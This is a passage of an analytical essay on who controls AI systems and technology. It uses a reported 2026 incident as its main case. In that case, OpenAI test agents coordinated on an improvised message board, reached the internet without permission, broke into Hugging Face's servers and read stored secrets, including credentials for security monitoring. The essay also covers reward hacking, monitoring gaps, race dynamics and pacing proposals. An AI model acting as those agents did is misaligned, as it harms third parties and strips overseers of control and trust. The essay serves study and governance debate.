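Rosenbacke and colleagues disagree with List and Pettit because they want a named person to be responsible and do not accept "the organisation" as an answer. People whose names are on the record have a reason to ask questions before signing, but the organisation can also blame them to protect itself, as the one prosecution at Boeing shows. Rosenbacke and colleagues recognise this danger, and would have reviewers judge whether the person weighed the evidence and answered the critics, rather than how things turned out. As an example of the problem with judging outcomes, they mention surgeons who keep their death rates down by refusing the sickest patients. Their evidence is mostly analogy, drawn from a list of fifty older devices, from football referees to the devil's advocate, that they chose to illustrate the principle. Three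 of the four disclose that they also work on tools for reviewing decisions.

### What OpenAI's staff knew, and when

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 shows how a company can have the information and the power to stop a system, while the people with that power lack the information. The dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

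| Date | What happened inside OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Late May | One team sees an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert. Staff on call trace it to agents using the board and decide that the tests need not stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, the security team opens an incident. It later rebuilds the affected service, which wipes the board, and the tests resume |
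| 11 to 13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's servers |
| 19 July | Another alert leads staff to start stopping the tests |

OpenAI had no dependable channel between the people who could see what the system was doing and the people who could stop it. It says that the leaders who handled the response on 5 July did not know that the message board existed or what it meant, although two groups of colleagues had already come across it. Only an audit later in July made the significance of the May observations clear. On Hutchins's ship, by contrast, a sailor who took a bearing had a telephone line to the person who needed it. *Holistic bow-tie model of meaningful human control over effective systems* (Flemisch, Baltzer and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar connection in riding, where rider and horse can share control because the reins let them negotiate direction and speed.

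Some of the gaps were in the company's rules. OpenAI's monitors that read a model's written reasoning did not run on these tests, and the company estimates that they would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* covers released models but only "in some cases" models used internally, and the model that drove most of the attack was internal. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), most of the safety rules OpenAI was rewriting in August dated from 2023, when many of the dangers were still theoretical.

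Staff were able to stop the tests when they decided to on 19 July, but Axios reports that by then agents had gained administrator-level access to part of OpenAI's cloud infrastructure and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring. The computer scientist Stuart Russell told a conference in November that OpenAI had lost control of "a big chunk of their own compute infrastructure", according to Hindustan Times' *'Significant loss of control'*. Institutional delay had started to reduce the company's technical control, and a few more weeks might have reduced it much further.

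This partly fits Perrow's account. Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'* quotes a United Nations panel of scientists that found failures "in several layers at once", from network isolation to monitoring and response. But seven or eight weeks passed between the first observations and the halt, so the system was loosely coupled for most of the time. Britain's AI Security Institute responded faster when agents in one of its own tests took unauthorised actions online. According to Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI*, it stopped the runs and isolated the machines within an hour of noticing unusual data transfers on 28 July. The comparison slightly favours the institute, because the agents had already acted before staff noticed the transfers and the hour began.

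### Whose failure was it?

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and its critics disagree about what kind of failure the incident was. The panel's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) counts control as lost when people cannot reliably steer, limit or stop an AI system that acts on its own. The panel accepts that OpenAI overlooked basic security, but is more worried that current training can lead agents to adopt their own goals and conceal what they do. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, object that this shifts the blame from the company to the model. They argue that the system worked as it was built to, because OpenAI gave agents a fixed goal, removed the legitimate ways to reach it and enforced the rules weakly, which led to harmful shortcuts. They want the law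 to hold the company liable, which does not require settling how dangerous future AI will be.

OpenAI's figures support much of this. None of its models had solved 198 of the 898 test tasks, and those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The company had in effect set impossible problems and left the agents no safe way to give up. But the model's training mattered too, because it had sometimes rewarded agents for getting round obstacles by improper means. AI as Normal Technology's *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents* combines the two views. It argues that known precautions would have prevented this incident and that companies should be liable for what their agents do, but that controlling more capable agents will take new research and standards for how companies govern themselves. That seems right, since liability gives a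 company a reason to control its agents but not the technical means to do so.

### What outsiders could see

OpenAI invited two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to study the agents' behaviour. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe six days of work at the company's offices, with access to over a thousand full transcripts. They found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The researchers took no payment. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, but they state that they noted any removal that was important to their conclusions.

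The terms left out what OpenAI's staff knew, which is the question that matters most for institutional control. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the investigators to look only at 7 to 13 July, so the observations in May and the decision on 27 June fell outside their main period. Wijk and colleagues add that OpenAI's investigation and planned remedies were out of scope. The public therefore has an independent account of what the agents did, but depends on OpenAI to learn what its staff knew. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants future investigators to be able to interview staff, run the models themselves and see complete records.

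Aviation's investigators already have powers like these, and its confidential reports catch problems before anyone dies. Three American agencies took a step in that direction in October 2026 by publishing voluntary guidance that defines "control incidents" as cases where highly capable agents go significantly beyond their limits without anyone telling them to. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* argues that organisations and countries also need a common format for reporting near misses. They need one because, as the UN panel's *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* notes, no single organisation or country sees enough incidents to spot every pattern.

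### Who holds formal power in the AI companies

Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing in October 2026 describes an unusual division of power between a trust and the company's founders, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk...* (2026). The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees may not directly own the company's stock, elects most of the board. On almost everything else, the seven co-founders have 50.1% of the vote through a single share held by their holding company. They can outvote all other shareholders combined, even after giving away most of their own stock, until fewer than three of them have remained in the holding company for 90 days. The trust's power has no end date, but the company can amend it.

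Anthropic's trust gives its trustees authority and some independence from the share price. But choosing directors is a slow way to intervene. A trustee who wanted to stop a dangerous training run would first have to hear about it, then persuade or replace directors, who would have to instruct the managers. The managers, and whoever can give them orders, control decisions made within days. The trust has more control over what sort of people will run Anthropic in five years.

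OpenAI has added controls closer to where its models run. Besides the halt system, which stops a job's output within 35 seconds of an order, *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes one review before staff can use a research model and another before release. The July incident showed that a model can do harm before any customer sees it, and these reviews address that gap. OpenAI has also promised clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. In September its staff lost two and a half hours because they still did not know whether a run should have stopped, so OpenAI needs to test the rules as well as write them.

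The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board sits above the managers and oversaw the company's review of the July incident, according to OpenAI (2026). The AI researcher Paul Christiano is a member. In lectures published as *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), he argued that AI developers should probably slow down now, and said he was speaking only for himself. He is the kind of identifiable, informed person that Rosenbacke and colleagues look for, but his "no" is one member's opinion. Before a rocket launch, by contrast, a single "no-go" from any station holds the rocket. Whether one committee member can stop anything depends on the committee's voting rule, which matters as much as who its members are.

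Outside checks remain weaker. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to give independent evaluators the same access as employees, but Rosenbacke and colleagues noted in October that no leading laboratory had said who outside the company could stop anything. They compare this with bank supervision, where banks cannot dismiss their supervisors, who can begin with a letter and go as far as revoking a licence. Even those powers have no effect if supervisors don't use them, as when Credit Suisse collapsed in 2023 after years of warnings from its supervisor.

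Six companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, agreed in the White House accord of September 2026 to hire outside auditors by 31 December. Reuters reports in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the auditors may start before anyone has settled what they should check. Auditors also have a reason to be lenient with clients that hire and pay them. Arthur Andersen, for example, earned millions as Enron's auditor, approved its accounts and collapsed after Enron did. The new auditors will be able to find faults but not stop a run unless the standards give them the power to intervene.

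### Telling the three cases apart

One way to find out where control lies is to imagine that equally competent strangers had held the same posts.

| Case | With other people in the same posts | Who had control |
|---|---|---|
| A carrier's deck | Somebody would still stop the flying | The organisation |
| The Soviet warning bunker, 1983 | By his own account, Petrov's colleagues would have passed on the alarm | Petrov |
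| The FAA after the first 737 MAX crash | Officials with the same estimate could have grounded the aircraft | The officials, who did not use it |
| OpenAI's tests, late May to mid-July | The message from one team would probably still not have reached the other | Neither |

If the correction would happen whoever was on duty, it comes from the organisation's routines, and the organisation has control in a sense that no member does. A carrier comes close to testing this, because it replaces much of its crew every year. If the outcome depends on who is in the post, that person has control, and the organisation is only lucky or unlucky in who it has there. If no competent replacement would have made a difference, because information and authority were held in different places, then neither had control. OpenAI's case is less clear for 27 June, when other staff on call might have stopped the tests,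 although they too would have lacked the observations from May.

Collective control still depends on people at a higher level. Somebody decided that any sailor may stop work on the deck, and somebody could withdraw that rule. So an organisation can control a system that no one inside it controls from day to day, but the people who can change its rules share control over whether this continues. They can also test this arrangement before an accident happens, for example by planting a harmless oddity in one team's records and timing how long news of it takes to reach someone who can halt the system. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest recording the same interval for real warnings. At OpenAI in 2026, that interval was seven or eight weeks.

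## Can humanity as a whole control its technology?

An organisation can control a system because somebody has the authority to set its goals and change its rules. Humanity has no board or regulator that could order it to stop. Yet people often say that "we" are losing control of technology, or must keep it. In *Are We Losing Control?*, Edward Lee argues that we cannot lose control of technology because we never had it.

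### Fishing boats and Facebook

Lee's doubts begin with who "we" are. He finds it "patently absurd" that all 7.8 billion people then alive could collectively control anything, and he does not treat any smaller group as in charge either.

Lee also rejects what he calls digital creationism, the belief that every feature of a technology comes from somebody's deliberate decision. After 40 years of writing software, he compares the programmer's pride to that of a shopper who sees a bag of groceries as a personal achievement. Programming languages, libraries and other people's code shape a program more than the programmer's own choices do. Lee quotes the French philosopher Alain, who wrote that Brittany's boat builders copy the fishing boats that come home, so in effect the sea determines the design. Engineers similarly supply variations, and users decide which ones spread. Facebook also changes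 its users, which affects how they go on to change it.

Lee concludes that governments regulate technology in the wrong way. Privacy laws try to change companies' behavior, but people keep giving up their data even when companies disclose in the small print what will happen to it. He would educate the public and apply incentives and penalties to users as well as producers. He hopes such nudges can redirect technology as they can a supertanker. Lee has since added that making every design decision ethically would provide little assurance against bad outcomes.

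The supertanker comparison fits poorly with the claim that control doesn't exist, because tugs reliably nudge a tanker into the berth its captain has chosen, which is control by most definitions. Evolution is also compatible with control. Farmers bred cows that give far more milk by choosing which animals reproduced, long before anyone knew what a gene was. Lee's argument shows that designers are not in control of technology, but it leaves open whether anyone could direct a technology's evolution as farmers direct a herd's.

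The French sociologist Jacques Ellul argued in *The Technological Society* (1954) that "technique", his word for all efficient methods from machines to management, develops by its own logic. He thought that people no longer really choose once they can measure which method is most efficient, and that every problem caused by a technique calls for a further technique. This is too strong, because people still make such choices. Germany closed its last nuclear power stations in 2023 while France kept its own running, and airlines gave up supersonic flight.

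In *Autonomous Technology* (1977), the American political theorist Langdon Winner described a subtler process, which he called reverse adaptation, in which people choose a system to serve their aims and then adjust their aims to what the system needs. For example, a town might build wide roads so that its residents can reach the shops, and end up judging its streets by how many cars use them. German energy policy is consistent with Winner's account, because he was describing how people's aims change after they come to depend on a system, which they may still abandon with some difficulty.

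### Too early to know, too late to change

The British scholar David Collingridge explained in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) why societies so often regulate technology late. When a technology is new, people can change it easily but do not know what harm it will do. By the time they know, industries and habits depend on it, and change is slow and expensive. In the 1900s a British royal commission thought the worst problem with cars was the dust they raised from untarred roads, and it could hardly have foreseen suburbs where people need a car.

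Fast growth makes the dilemma worse. Suppose 1,000 people own a new machine, and the number doubles every year. The machine injures one owner in 10,000 each year, and doctors notice the pattern only at about 100 injuries a year. That happens in year 10, when just over a million people own one. If doctors could spot the pattern at ten injuries a year, they would notice it in year 7, when 128,000 people own one. Better monitoring would make the recall one-eighth the size, but the recall would still come long after the design could have been changed in one workshop.

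Collingridge advised people to prefer technologies whose mistakes are quick to discover and easy to correct, and to keep alternatives available, because he did not think better forecasting would solve the problem. This advice is harder to follow when a technology spreads faster than politicians act. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, compares slow political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello.

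### Why rivals race when both would rather not

Even people who know about a danger early may fail to act on it because they have competitors. Suppose two companies, A and B, are developing the same risky technology, and each can hold back or race. In the table, A's payoff comes first, and higher numbers are better.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

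Suppose two rivals, A and B, each choose whether to race or hold back, and a higher score is a better outcome. If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. A does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both race and get 1 each, although both would have got 3 if they had held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and Chin and colleagues describe the nuclear arms race as one.

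There are several ways out of the race, and each requires something that can be missing in practice. A penalty works if it lowers a racing company's payoff by more than 1, because holding back then gives the company a higher payoff whatever its rival does. But someone must be able to impose the penalty on both companies.

Repetition can also work. Suppose the companies make the choice every month, there is a 90% chance each time that the game goes on for another month, and each will hold back until it discovers that the other is racing and will then race for good. If a cheat goes undiscovered for k months, holding back pays when

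3 ≥ 4 × (1 − 0.9ᵏ) + 1 × 0.9ᵏ

This is true only for up to ten months. An agreement can therefore hold without police if cheating is discovered soon enough.

If the technology is so dangerous that winning the race would hurt the winner too, the payoff for racing alone might be only 2, less than the 3 each company gets if both hold back. Each company then prefers to hold back if the other does, and to race if the other races. If company A thinks B will hold back with probability p, A expects 3p from holding back and 2p + (1 − p) from racing, so holding back is better when p is above one half. The outcome therefore depends on whether the companies trust each other to hold back, and a company that can prove its restraint makes it rational for its rival to hold back too.

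80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (2026) points out that a company that holds back for a week may lose customers, investors and researchers to rivals, so no company wants to be the first to slow down. In 2025 OpenAI wrote into its safety rules that it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

The 0 for holding back alone may be too low for countries. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese laboratories are six to seven months behind American ones, but would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not learn from American models and methods. If American companies released their models later, their Chinese rivals would have less to copy and might slow down too. Limits on American computing power would reduce the lead, but probably not eliminate it. If this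 is right, the United States could slow down considerably without an agreement, though the estimate depends on how much Chinese progress comes from following American work.

### How governments saved the ozone layer

Chin and colleagues accept much of Lee's description. They write that humanity has no central authority, no explicit objectives and no deliberately designed control loop, and that its goals emerge from the interaction of billions of people. But they hold that humanity sometimes behaves as a single controller, citing the ban on chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals that manufacturers used in refrigerators, foams and spray cans.

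| Part of the loop | What people did |
|---|---|
| Sensing | In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would break down high in the atmosphere and destroy ozone, which shields the ground from ultraviolet light. In 1985 British scientists reported a seasonal hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica |
| Deciding | In 1987, 24 countries and the European Economic Community signed the Montreal Protocol, which committed them to halve their use of CFCs |
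| Intervening | After further evidence, governments agreed in 1990 to end production and in 1992 to do so sooner, by 1996 in rich countries |
| Sensing again | In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising since about 2012. Others traced much of the rise to eastern China, and by 2019 emissions had dropped again |

Every country eventually joined the Montreal Protocol. Scientists expect ozone to return to its 1980 level over most of the world by about 2040 and over Antarctica by about 2066. The treaty's ban on ozone-destroying chemicals also led many manufacturers to switch to hydrofluorocarbons, which don't destroy ozone but do warm the climate. In 2016, governments agreed to cut those as well.

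The ban succeeded partly because the payoffs were unusually favourable. As the legal scholar Cass Sunstein has pointed out, American officials estimated that the cuts agreed in Montreal would cost the United States about $21 billion. They estimated the benefits, mostly from avoided skin cancers, at about $1.4 trillion if the country acted alone and $3.6 trillion if others joined. Cutting was therefore the best choice for the United States, the largest producer of CFCs, whatever other countries did, so it did not face a prisoner's dilemma.

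The Montreal Protocol's negotiators gave other countries incentives to join. Members agreed to stop trading in CFCs with countries that stayed out, which penalised any country that kept making them while others stopped. Poorer countries had ten extra years to comply and, from the early 1990s, a fund that paid their costs of switching. It also helped that few companies made CFCs and that they could develop substitutes. DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, announced in 1988 that it would stop.

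The ozone ban is strong evidence against Lee's claim that outlawing specific technologies will not work. It also shows that collective control does not require billions of people to act together, since a few hundred scientists, officials and managers did most of the work and governments made everybody else comply. Lee could reply that CFCs hardly coevolved with their users. Few people cared which gas came out of a spray can, whereas people organise their friendships and working days around phones and social media. The ban shows that humanity can control some technologies, but it was an easier case than most.

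### A ban that nobody could check

In 1972 the Soviet Union, the United States, Britain and dozens of other countries signed a treaty that banned the development and production of biological weapons. The treaty had no inspectors. Within a few years the Soviet government had secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history, with tens of thousands of staff. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Officials blamed tainted meat. Western governments were suspicious but had little proof until a senior scientist defected in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the programme in 1992.

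The Soviet government did not expect other countries to give up biological weapons. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of the Soviet programme, later wrote that he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were lying when they said they had done so. Without inspections, neither side could have convinced the other, so the expectation that others would cheat helped to cause cheating. The cheating also went unproven for some 15 years, too long for fear of discovery to deter anyone.

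The United States and the Soviet Union controlled their weapons better when each could check that the other was complying. In a 1987 treaty, they agreed to scrap their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Rosenbacke and colleagues note that the two countries let each other's inspectors onto their missile sites. By 1991 they had destroyed 2,692 missiles. The treaty lasted until 2019, when the United States withdrew after accusing Russia of deploying a banned missile.

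AI development lies between the two cases. Training the largest models takes data centres that use as much electricity as a city, which inspectors could find more easily than a laboratory that grows anthrax. But an improvement in training methods can be a few pages of code. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* presents restraint within one country as more promising than restraint between countries, but leaves open an extraordinary international effort once AI starts to transform the world.

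### Losing influence a little at a time

A race is a contest that somebody notices. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could also lose their influence over society through ordinary decisions, without a dramatic advance in AI and without a machine that is hostile to them. Economies, states and cultures have served people reasonably well, the argument goes, partly because they could not run without them. It has four steps:

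1. Companies need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and cultures need people to write and talk. This dependence gives people power beyond their votes and purchases.
2. AI becomes a cheaper or better substitute for people in one role after another. Each employer, official or reader who adopts it has a good reason to.
3. As the dependence shrinks, institutions have less reason to respond to human needs. A government that gets most of its money by taxing AI companies loses less when its citizens strike.
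4. The changes reinforce one another. Companies that need few people can lobby for laws that suit them, and AI-written media can make those laws seem normal.

People could grow richer while this happened. Suppose they do 60% of the spending in an economy of 100 units, and companies and machines do the rest. If the economy grows to 2,000 units and people's share drops to 6%, they spend 120 units, twice as much as before. But businesses that once earned most of their income from people now earn 94% of it elsewhere, and would lose little by ignoring them. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment, as distinct from absolute disempowerment, in which people can no longer secure what they need. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) models a path to absolute disempowerment in which AI displaces workers until they cannot afford to live.

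Kulveit and colleagues are concerned with losing influence, which people plainly do have, so Lee's objection that nobody can lose a control they never had does not answer their argument. Chin and colleagues add evidence that AI already affects which goals people hold. They cite a 2023 experiment with about 5,000 users of X, in which switching on the algorithmic feed moved people's political attitudes in a conservative direction. The shift persisted after they went back to a chronological feed.

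*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that scenarios of this kind assume uninterrupted technological progress while people gradually lose their power. That progress could be interrupted, because AI companies need investors, electricity, chips and political permission. A society with mass unemployment might withdraw some of these long before people became powerless. But this would help only if people acted while they still had influence.

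Another reply is that people could keep their influence through AI. If everyone had an assistant that faithfully served their interests, it could warn them of bad laws, bargain for them and organise them. This would be a real safeguard, but better-funded groups would have better assistants, and advice does little for people who have nothing they can withhold as leverage.

States that rely on oil revenue offer a partial test, since their governments also depend little on taxing their citizens' work. Many are autocracies, which fits the third step. Norway is a stable democracy that shares its oil wealth widely, but it had strong institutions before it found oil. The comparison suggests that disempowerment is a serious tendency, but that people can prevent it provided they secure their rights before their labour loses its value.

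Kulveit and colleagues recommend measuring how much influence people have, limiting AI's influence, and strengthening people's. Measurement requires the least agreement of the three. Without it, governments, like Collingridge's royal commission, would be unable to tell whether the problem had begun.

### The attempt to slow AI in 2026

In July 2026, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the American government to support international work on tools for slowing AI development. According to the letter, as reproduced in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". The signatories wanted the ability to slow down if it became necessary, which the world lacked, but did not ask for a slowdown at the time.

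In September Amodei went further, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on the risks can keep up. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* lists the steps he proposed: outside evaluators inside each company, common standards among companies in democracies, and an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian states. Rosenbacke and colleagues record that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceX broadly agreed with him. In their summary, the leaders' position is that the pace is too fast and that none of them can slow down alone.

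Several people who could each have helped to slow AI agreed that it was moving too fast, but the two governments that could have required them all to slow down refused. According to Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", and China's *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to preserve American dominance.

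On 30 November Anthropic, acting alone, delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and bring the model's behaviour closer to what its developers intend. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Amodei called six weeks substantial because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The company also promised to wait 14 days before using each new leading model to develop more capable ones, and proposed that the law require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

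*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) estimates the effects with a model built by Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same group's model to estimate the delay to superintelligence, AI far more capable than people.

| Measure | What it postpones | Estimated delay |
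|---|---|---|
| Six-week training delay, once | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Superintelligence | 37 days |
| 60- to 90-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |
| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days |

The training delay has so little effect because Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime. Lifland thinks the 2 to 3 days are a slight underestimate. A waiting period has more effect because it recurs with every model, but researchers can keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Amodei had hoped to gain "an extra year or two", but 126 days is about a third of a year. All these figures come from modelling by one group, which expects AI to speed up its own development dramatically. If that expectation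 is wrong, there is less of a runaway process to delay.

The delay might still matter as a signal if it makes rivals more likely to expect restraint. But rivals would have to believe the delay is real, and Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or will see the day training starts. The blog still accepts that the company moved something, because Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its share prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. Critics also doubt that Anthropic's example mainly encourages caution. thezvi's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* argues that the company draws others into a faster race by competing at the frontier to show that safety pays.

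Amodei calls a full pause "infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible, use the time to negotiate with China, and resume slowly only if the talks failed. Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* says his group's plan for a joint American and Chinese pause of a couple of years reads a bit like a fairy tale, and doubts that world leaders would set politics aside. The disagreement is over whether China would keep racing, which nobody can settle without making an offer, and whether either side could detect cheating.

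Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to who is making the proposal. Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares, and he thinks companies in that position should not regulate themselves. This is a practical form of Lee's question about "we". When Amodei writes that "we" must slow down, the heads of a few companies would decide how much, and everybody else would live with the result.

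In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan expect AI to keep improving quickly and call it transformative, but they argue that the pace of its effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on its capabilities. A hospital, for example, has to change its records, training and legal arrangements before a better diagnostic program helps anyone. They therefore urge governments to reform institutions, and consider society's resilience the most neglected defence. If they are right, people can already slow AI's effects, because they decide how fast to adopt what companies invent.

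That brake works on products that customers must choose to use. It worked much less well in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face before OpenAI had released the model behind most of the attack. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply to an earlier statement of Narayanan and Kapoor's position, is based on the same worry. It forecasts that AI will start improving itself within two to ten years and overcome the limits on which Narayanan and Kapoor's slower forecast depends. Institutions will probably set the pace for most uses of AI, but a few dangerous capabilities may take effect as soon as somebody has them.

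### Governing how systems change

Most proposals set out beforehand how a technology should behave. Van de Poel (2023), in *AI, Control and Unintended Consequences*, argues that this cannot be enough for AI systems that keep learning. He distinguishes three causes of unintended consequences: developers were careless, they lacked knowledge that nobody could have had, or the outcome depended on events that had not yet happened. More careful design helps only with carelessness. He also rejects the idea of giving machines moral reasoning so they can police themselves, partly because more complex systems tend to bring more surprises.

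He would instead use what he calls meta-values to govern how a system may change. Its developers must be able to monitor it, explain how it came to behave as it does, answer for it, and adapt it or return it to an earlier state. They could make that return possible by storing old versions, as software companies do. Ordinary values such as fairness can vary with the setting and be revised over time, but he wants developers to build in the meta-values so that learning cannot remove them.

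Suppose a bank's lending program learns from each month's loans and gradually starts refusing people from one district. A rule against this would work only if somebody had thought of it beforehand. Under van de Poel's approach, the bank would notice the drift, establish when it began, restore the version from before then and correct the cause. This is similar to Collingridge's advice to keep mistakes easy to correct, and nobody has to predict the mistake.

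Van de Poel also values leaving users some freedom to use a system in ways its designers did not plan, though engineers usually try to prevent such uses. He would still keep the safer design of a chainsaw that runs only while the user presses both a switch and the handle. But if designers removed all such freedom from AI systems, people could not step in when something unexpected happened, and later generations could not adapt the systems to their own values.

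His proposal makes particular systems reversible, but he accepts that their effects may not be. If a bank restores last year's program, that won't reopen businesses that closed because they couldn't get a loan. Developers who publish a model for anyone to download cannot recall the copies. A company racing its competitors also has a reason not to return to a weaker version, so reversibility may have no practical effect unless the law requires it of those competitors too.

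People can only go back from a technology if they still have an alternative to it. Chin and colleagues report an estimate that three companies supplied 88% of the market for language models sold to businesses through programming interfaces in late 2025, and warn that similar models can make the same mistakes everywhere at once. They suggest obligations that grow with a company's importance to society, as they do for the largest banks. Bank regulators sort those banks into five classes with rising capital requirements, and keep the top class empty to deter any bank from growing into it.
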